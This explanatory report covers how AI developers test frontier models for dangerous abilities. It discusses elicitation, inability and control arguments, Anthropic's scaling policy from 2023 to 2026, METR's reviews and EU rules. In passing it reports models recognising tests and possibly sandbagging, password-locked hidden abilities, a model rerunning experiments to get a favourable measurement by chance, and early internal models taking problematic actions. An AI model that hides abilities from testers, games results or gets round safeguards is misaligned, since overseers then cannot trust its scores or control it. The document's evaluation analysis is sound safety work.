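In practice the developer would need results from more than two models, and a gain measured on the ability in question, because a figure from maths tests may be badly wrong for hacking. The developer could get a better figure by retesting an older model each year with the newest scaffolds to see how much its score has risen. Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest score that models typically reach at each level of compute. They found that models fresh from their initial training were already close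 to that score on a test of knowledge, but far below it on maths and on following instructions. This suggests that margins should be wider for abilities that depend on reasoning than for those that depend mainly on knowledge.

Developers that keep a model on their own servers can accept a smaller margin if they watch how people use it and can block a dangerous new technique.

### Recovering a hidden ability by fine-tuning

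A tester who suspects that a prompt is failing to draw out an ability can fine-tune the model on the task instead. It is hard to check how well this works, because testers do not normally know which abilities a prompt has missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

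A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For coding and maths, a single worked solution often sufficed. Multiple-choice exams took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. This is encouraging for testers, who may have good examples of only part of a dangerous task.

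Fine-tuning sometimes fell short. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance improved but often remained well below the tested model's true level, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers added. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous abilities. When models had to explain mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the models could not imitate them well.

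The third problem arose when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers. Rewards alone often worked, but they failed when the model's first attempts were so poor that it almost never got one. For the same reason, the 4-billion-parameter model learned nothing from programming puzzles until it received partial credit.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. The researchers had trained their models specifically for each task, which may have made the abilities easier to recover. When they locked some very small models from the start of training instead of afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Their experiments also covered only abilities that the right prompt could reveal, not those that appear when a model gets new tools or a better scaffold. The method is least reliable for tasks that a model does better than any human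 expert, which may be where testers need it most, because nobody can write good demonstrations of those tasks.

Models also increasingly recognise tests and may underperform on them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without stating this in its output. Low scores therefore show the upper limit of a model's capability only if it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

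## Inferring safety from low scores: biology and AI-research tests

AI companies long relied on low test scores as their main reason for thinking a model safe to release, even though it is difficult to elicit a model's best performance. They argued that a low-scoring model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its users tried. Researchers call this an inability argument, and Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* uses the phrase "safety-through-incompetence". In 2025 and 2026, the argument lost much of its support in two areas, biological weapons and AI research, as models began to pass tests that earlier models had failed.

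### The steps of the argument

Inability arguments are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal start of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI company might use to show that its system is safe, and compares them to reasons for thinking that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). Inability is the simplest argument because it requires no trust in the model or in the barriers around it.

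The core of an inability argument has four steps:

1. Causing a certain harm requires skill S.
2. Test T measures S, so a model with that skill could pass T.
3. The model fails T, even after strong elicitation.
4. The model therefore lacks S and cannot yet cause the harm.

Clymer and colleagues add two conditions. The model must remain unable to do the task for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from experience or users modify it. The testers must also be roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause the harm. Otherwise the conclusion holds only for the model as it was when tested and the methods the testers thought of.

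*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for hacking. In its main example, a model helps someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The testers use challenges from hacking competitions as safe stand-ins and measure how well non-experts and junior security workers do on them without the model. The developer must then show that a non-expert with the model still does worse than a junior security worker without it. Testers begin with the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

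The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If an argument depends on six independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only 74% sure that all six are true. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. An argument with a 26% chance of containing a false claim cannot by itself support a figure that low, even though a false claim would not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

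### Where each kind of surprise breaks it

| Surprise | What it undermines | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted ability | The claim that the harm requires skill S, since there may be another way to cause it | Watch for new kinds of attack after release |
| Under-elicited ability | The claim that the model failed at its best | Fine-tune the model, improve its tools and leave a safety margin |
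| Jump in level | The claim that the model, or a later version, will remain unable | Test more often and leave a safety margin |

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which the developer can test for, and novel ones, which it has to monitor for after release because testers cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer also needs a plan for revising its safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

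According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations have not taken even the earlier step of listing misuse scenarios systematically, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

A jump in capability makes an argument about an earlier version out of date, and it could also weaken the case that a model is not sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model could not hide an ability from testers who fine-tune it unless its own abilities had suddenly and greatly increased. They propose smooth scaling trends as evidence that this has not happened. If abilities can jump, that evidence is weaker.

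Testers can also choose the wrong tests even when no capability emerges unexpectedly. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly, and they recommend that outsiders check the selection.

### What a run of failures can show

Even with a perfect test, a model may fail through bad luck. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate,

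p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

The table also shows what an attacker with 12 tries could achieve at that upper limit.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 12 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30% |
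| 300 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% |

Biology tests often include few attempts, because each may take an expert days. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Expert graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic would have treated a single such plan as a sign of notable capability. But if one in ten biologists could produce such a plan, a trial with ten people would produce none 35% of the time.

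OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains a similar case from hacking. ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, tried to steal data from a simulated online shop. It failed in all 30 attempts without help and in all 30 attempts with a rough plan of the attack. Each set of failures is consistent with a success rate as high as 9.5% per attempt, which would give an attacker with 12 tries a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

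OpenAI warned that its usual method of calculating uncertainty, which repeatedly resamples the model's attempts, can give misleadingly narrow ranges when success rates are near zero. If every attempt has failed, every resample contains only failures, so the method gives a range from 0% to 0%, however few attempts there were.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of what an attacker might try. Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and all 100 fail. The upper limit of 3% applies to the model's average success rate on those ten tasks. Because the tester sampled only ten tasks, the model might still be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks.

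More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they cannot reveal a skill the test leaves out or make up for weak elicitation. A model that needs a better scaffold may keep failing no matter how many attempts it gets.

Testers can measure the safety margin by making the task easier until the model succeeds, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. In OpenAI's simulation, ChatGPT agent usually succeeded once it had part of the code for the attack. This result is more informative than the 60 failures alone because it shows how much help the model needed.

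### Biology tests in 2025

Anthropic used the inability argument openly when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, explaining that most of its tests for catastrophic risks were rule-out tests. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

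Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not shown that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4's biology results were mixed.

| Test | Result that would support inability | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Scores no more than 2.8 times the control group's | 2.53 times |
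| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Below the expert average of 22% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on fewer than 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. All the plans contained critical failures. The ratio between the two scores, 2.53, was below Anthropic's limit, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out danger.

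That caution was reasonable, because a small change in the lower score can change the ratio a lot. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have reached 2.8. With groups this small, a difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

No single low score was trustworthy enough to outweigh the high ones. Logically, failing at one necessary skill would have shown that Opus 4 was incapable, and it fell well short on the weapons questions. But Anthropic considered the scoring of those questions unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. It also considered written plans a much weaker stand-in for real attacks, which depend on materials, persistence and hands-on skill.

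Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know the model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". The company could rule out the model reaching a higher threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. It also kept its ordinary safeguards for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, whose ratio in the planning trial was 1.70.

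OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model's test results were mixed too. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it beat 80% of experts with doctorates but not the experts' combined answers. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert.

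OpenAI's reasoning shows how an inability argument can gradually stop holding without any sudden jump in capability. Earlier models had already been close to the "High" threshold, and ChatGPT agent was only slightly better. OpenAI wrote that each recent gain might look minor, but that several together could move a model past the threshold. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it might never have noticed the combined gain. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.

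In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. They concluded that low scores were a good sign that a model added little risk, but that high scores were very ambiguous. Most of the public benchmarks had become too easy, and none captured the full difficulty of laboratory work. Sceptics argue that a lack of hands-on skill and equipment would hold amateurs back, and the companies' tests barely addressed either obstacle. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible.

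They also found that the companies published too little about many of their tests for outsiders to judge them. For example, Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement in its planning trial would indicate a significant danger. But the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Four of the eight companies appeared to have published nothing about biology tests for their models.

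The inability argument lasted longer for harder forms of biological misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic applied its strong safeguards to Claude Mythos Preview without settling whether the model had passed the lower threshold. It still argued that the model could not give significant help with novel weapons that would be far more destructive than known ones. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, and Anthropic would have been concerned if a third had.

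If the 13 experts were a random sample, their giving no top ratings would imply that at most 21% of all such experts would give one, which is below that third. But other results suggested that the margin was shrinking. Biologists who wrote a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's warning level was 1.8 errors. Later in 2026, Anthropic again treated Claude Opus 5 as having the lower level of ability but not the higher.

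### When the AI-research tests ran out

Anthropic also tests whether its models could automate AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development might outpace the company's safety measures. Opus 4 scored well below the thresholds on most of these tests in May 2025. For example, it sped up the training of a small language model by an average factor of 3.0, short of the factor of 4 that an expert had achieved.

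By April 2026 the tests were no longer useful for this purpose. The table gives Anthropic's main results, except for the kernel task described in the previous section. The hours in the last column are Anthropic's estimates of how long an expert would need to match each threshold.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
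| Speeding up a small model's training | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times | 4 times (4 to 8 hours) |
| Teaching a four-legged robot to move (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second set of research tasks (score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 | 0.6 |

Mythos Preview passed every 4-hour and 8-hour threshold and two of the three 40-hour ones, missing only the compiler threshold. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that the model was short of a dangerous level, and did not use the results in its decision. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the same thresholds.

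These results do not show that Mythos Preview could automate AI research. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while real researchers also have to choose what to work on and judge whether their results are meaningful. Failing a rule-out test is evidence that a model lacks the capability in question, but passing only removes one reason for thinking the model safe.

Anthropic's threshold was much higher than any of these tasks. A model would cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. The company used less direct evidence to argue that Mythos Preview had not reached this level.

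Anthropic first had to show that AI was not the reason its models' general ability had been rising faster than before. It interviewed the researchers behind the main advances, who said that AI had given them little help. It also surveyed technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

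If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the rate of progress, then a fourfold gain would speed progress up by about 30%, well short of the threshold. But this figure depends on employees' guesses about their own productivity and on an estimate of how productivity affects progress, neither of which outsiders can check.

In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not discuss the question with the participants, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model. A year earlier, every researcher surveyed had agreed that Opus 4 could not do the job.

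The most important evidence was staff's daily experience of the model. Based on this, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risk, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, a user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model wrote, even after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them reruns of the same code to try to get a favorable measurement by chance.

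Daily use covers many kinds of work that a formal test would miss, and the examples show real weaknesses. But Anthropic selected these examples, so they don't measure how often the model fails. The failures may also reflect poor elicitation, although Anthropic had several employees working on such problems and doubted that better elicitation would solve them. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview was overconfident and ran short of time.

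Anthropic could draw on employees' daily experience with Mythos Preview only after they had used it widely, so it could not have used this evidence to judge beforehand whether internal use was safe. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model, and that its reasons were hard to show to others.

### Assuming the ability and adding safeguards

A developer that cannot rule out an ability can assume the model has it and release the model with safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. This avoids a long dispute over ambiguous scores and gives the developer time to improve its safeguards before they are certain to be needed. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of danger.

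The safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic's filters, which check requests and answers for help with such weapons, required moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model. Some of these, such as a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, slow down its own staff. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's measures for ChatGPT agent included refusing suspicious prompts and sending potentially unsafe requests to experts for review.

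Even an accurate filter can block many innocent users when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one request in a million is dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million requests, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones, many of them probably from biologists and doctors.

Safeguards also need their own safety argument. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, told Transformer that the developer then claims only that an AI cannot do dangerous things while the developer is watching closely, not that it cannot do them at all. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument and note that it has the same structure as an inability argument. The developer has to show that neither users nor the model can get around the safeguards. It does this largely by having people try and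 fail, so the limits on what failed attempts can prove apply here too.

The approach does not work for models with open weights, and it covers only the abilities that a developer thinks to assume. It may also weaken the incentive to measure. Anthropic has said that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the corresponding safeguards in place. That saves effort, but the company then knows less about how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed or someone stole it.

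The precaution is harder to apply to AI research. A filter can block questions about weapons with little effect on most customers, but Anthropic builds its models partly to do research, and its own staff are the users who matter most. Its May 2025 rules, which it later revised, required two things for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher: stronger security, and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic did part of this for Mythos Preview. It accepted that the model had enough autonomy and access to do serious damage if it had such goals, and published a separate assessment of that risk, which it judged very low but higher than for earlier models.

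## How early and how often to test: Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

A test result describes one model at one time. To rely on that result for longer, a developer has to decide how much its models may improve before it tests again, and how far below the danger level it should act. Anthropic set a number for each in September 2023, in the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped one number in 2024 and the other in 2026, and its reasons are some of the best evidence on whether safety margins work in practice.

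### Fourfold steps and a sixfold margin

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a new level before the security measures for that level were ready.

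Serious tests are slow, and a model keeps improving while testers work, so it was hard to stop in time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give early warning. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, meaning that a model that only just triggered a warning would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. It planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

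Suppose a model falls just short of setting off the alarm. By the next scheduled test, effective compute has grown fourfold, which is still below the sixfold danger level. The remaining factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) leaves room for training to continue during the tests.

That factor also has to cover the testers' mistakes. On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, the margin D − T in the first section's inequality, e + j ≤ D − T, is log 6, and the rise between tests, j, is log 4. This leaves log 1.5 for e, the amount by which testers underestimate the model. Most of the prompting and tool-use techniques in the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gains were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, so missing one of them could use up the allowance several times over. Anthropic took into account the best techniques it knew of when it judged a model's level, and testing every three months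 gave it a chance to add new ones.

The policy also set out what Anthropic would do if the testing scheme failed. If a model had passed the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down its weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Staff would also forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only to inform executives and the board.

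### How long the margin lasts

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a k-fold rise takes

log k / log g years.

Doubling the pace of progress doubles the logarithm of yearly growth, so sixfold growth becomes 36-fold (six squared). The table also includes an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year. Together they give ninefold yearly growth, or 81-fold at double the pace.

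| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a fourfold rise | Time to a sixfold rise | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 9.3 months | 12 months | 2.4-fold |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3-fold |
| 36-fold | 4.6 months | 6 months | 6-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

A developer that tests every six months stays well inside the margin in the first two rows. In the third row it has used up the margin by the next test, and in the fourth it has passed the danger level.

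Scheduling tests by compute instead of by the calendar solves part of this problem, since faster growth triggers the tests sooner. But testers also have less time to finish, because the spare factor of 1.5 lasts 2.7 months at sixfold annual growth and only 1.4 months at 36-fold growth.

Progress is also less even than these yearly averages. Suppose a new training method gives the next model ten times as much effective compute. If the previous model fell just short of triggering the alarm, the new one would be well past the danger level. Tests could still catch it before release, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the company would already have trained a model it had meant to delay until its security was ready.

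A model's abilities can jump without a rise in measured effective compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through results such as a model's loss, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss despite their difference in ability. A developer that tracked only loss would not have detected a fourfold rise in effective compute between them, and might not have tested o1 until the next scheduled date.

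### Why the sixfold margin went in 2024

In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. It said its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions".

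The last admission is the most important because it exposes a weakness in defenders' claim that testers need only bound a model's abilities, not forecast them. To know that a test will give warning at a sixth of the dangerous level of compute, testers have to forecast how fast the ability will grow over the next sixfold increase. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

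Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, dropped the fixed margin. A fourfold rise still triggered a full round of tests, but the calendar interval grew from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The longer interval gave them time for better elicitation, which reduces e, but it also allowed more improvement between tests, which increases j.

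Anthropic replaced the margin with a requirement that its testers argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. They also had to estimate informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise its scores before the next round of testing. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having reached that threshold. Anthropic applied this rule when it decided to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

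This was stricter in one way, because doubt now counted against the model. But outsiders had less to check. They could have asked whether a test gave a sixfold margin, whereas "sufficiently far" depends on the company's judgement.

In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its original promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It did so because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

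### Risk reports in place of pass or fail

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. Under earlier versions, the company had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards for a particular level, so it presented many tests as ruling an ability in or out. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said it would now emphasize this framing less. It must still address whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but every three to six months it now assesses the overall risk in a Risk Report, considering abilities, threats and safeguards together.

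The policy no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. This second rule covers models that the public cannot use, but staff may already have been using a model for some time before Anthropic makes that determination.

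Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the change that fixed thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

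Unpredictable abilities were only part of the case for giving up the old rules. Other reasons, including commercial competition, had little to do with testing. Governments had acted slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some security measures needed for more capable models. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry.

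A Risk Report can include evidence that doesn't fit a pass mark, such as staff's experience of using a model every day, but its conclusion still depends on sound reasoning. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

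### Dangers before release

In January 2025, METR had already made a broader objection to the timing of safety tests in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The piece compares these tests to crash tests for cars, which make sense because most of the danger comes from customers using the product. But a powerful AI model can cause harm before it has any customers, if thieves steal it, employees misuse it, or it pursues harmful goals of its own during training or internal use. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms.

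METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them.

METR recommended that companies forecast abilities before training and test for dangerous ones earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted better security, closer monitoring inside companies and more openness about unreleased models. METR still supported testing before release. It accepted that such tests can prevent many harms, including criminals' use of a public model for hacking, and called them "likely a necessary measure", though not a sufficient one.

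The objection applies less to Anthropic's 2023 policy than to the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that METR gave as examples. Anthropic planned to test during training and made further training conditional on its security measures. But it had no practice of reviewing models before its staff began using them widely.

Anthropic held its first such review, lasting 24 hours, before giving staff an early version of Mythos Preview, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. This was close to METR's minimum, but the review covered alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and did not fully assess the model's abilities. A day is also too short for studies like Anthropic's biology trials.

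The review did not catch everything. Anthropic reported that early internal versions took a few problematic actions, and that it discovered some flaws in its safety process only after staff had started using the model. But widespread internal use exposed those flaws, so a longer review might not have found them all.

Earlier testing also has risks, because testers have to run a model before anyone knows what it can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models caused a real intrusion into another company's systems during a safety evaluation.

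### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if AI progress reached twice the fastest sustained pace achieved without much help from AI, and if automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this doubling.

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether the pace had in fact changed, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a rare outside review of a developer's unreleased evidence. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

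The figure comes mainly from the index of general ability that Anthropic had used to measure the jump to Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
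| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

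Readers cannot easily judge for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

If effective compute had been growing sixfold a year and the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, a sixfold margin would last about six months instead of twelve. Across METR's wider range, it would last four to eleven months. METR's own study took 11 weeks, which shows how hard it is to keep up. At double the pace, effective compute would more than double in that time.

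The estimates were also too rough to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold itself, a twofold speed-up from AI. In its public Risk Report in August, the company described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

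In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

In 2023 forecasts only informed executives, but by 2026 a forecast alone was enough to cross a threshold. Acting on a forecast is the best protection against a capability jump larger than the margin, because the developer does not have to wait for a dangerous model to exist. However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than tests, especially when the evidence is secret.

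Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause training if the security measures for the next level were not ready. The current policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that crosses a threshold. It commits Anthropic to delay development mainly when the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all the competitors at the same level have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

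### How the European rules compare

Companies that sell general-purpose AI in the European Union also face legal duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a written framework for managing the most serious risks.

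The Code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires a safety margin but sets no number. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation during it, and safeguards that may fail. The first two correspond to j and e in the inequality. Setting no number avoids the false precision of Anthropic's sixfold figure, but leaves each company to decide how wide the margin should be.

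The Code takes a similar approach to retesting. Companies carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute or the stage of development. For their most capable models on the market, they must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for a model that has not changed. Six months is also the longest gap that Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. Growth of 36-fold a year would use up a sixfold margin in that time.

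After release, companies must keep looking for signs that their assessment was wrong, for example through user feedback and incident reports. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model to support this monitoring. Unlike a margin, these duties offer some protection against abilities that nobody listed before release.

Companies' frameworks are especially weak on abilities they don't list. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The scores are based on written promises, so a company's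 actual practice may be better or worse.

### Less time for outside testers

Shorter intervals between models also leave outside testers less time. Some told Axios in 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits, so they can't run large or thorough tests. The limits are especially restrictive now that hacking scores keep rising with larger token budgets.

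Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against governments. At those prices, 41 flaws, the number in ExploitBench, would cost about $2 million to $4 million.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to testing being voluntary for companies. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may find it hard to insist on more time or to publish unwelcome results.

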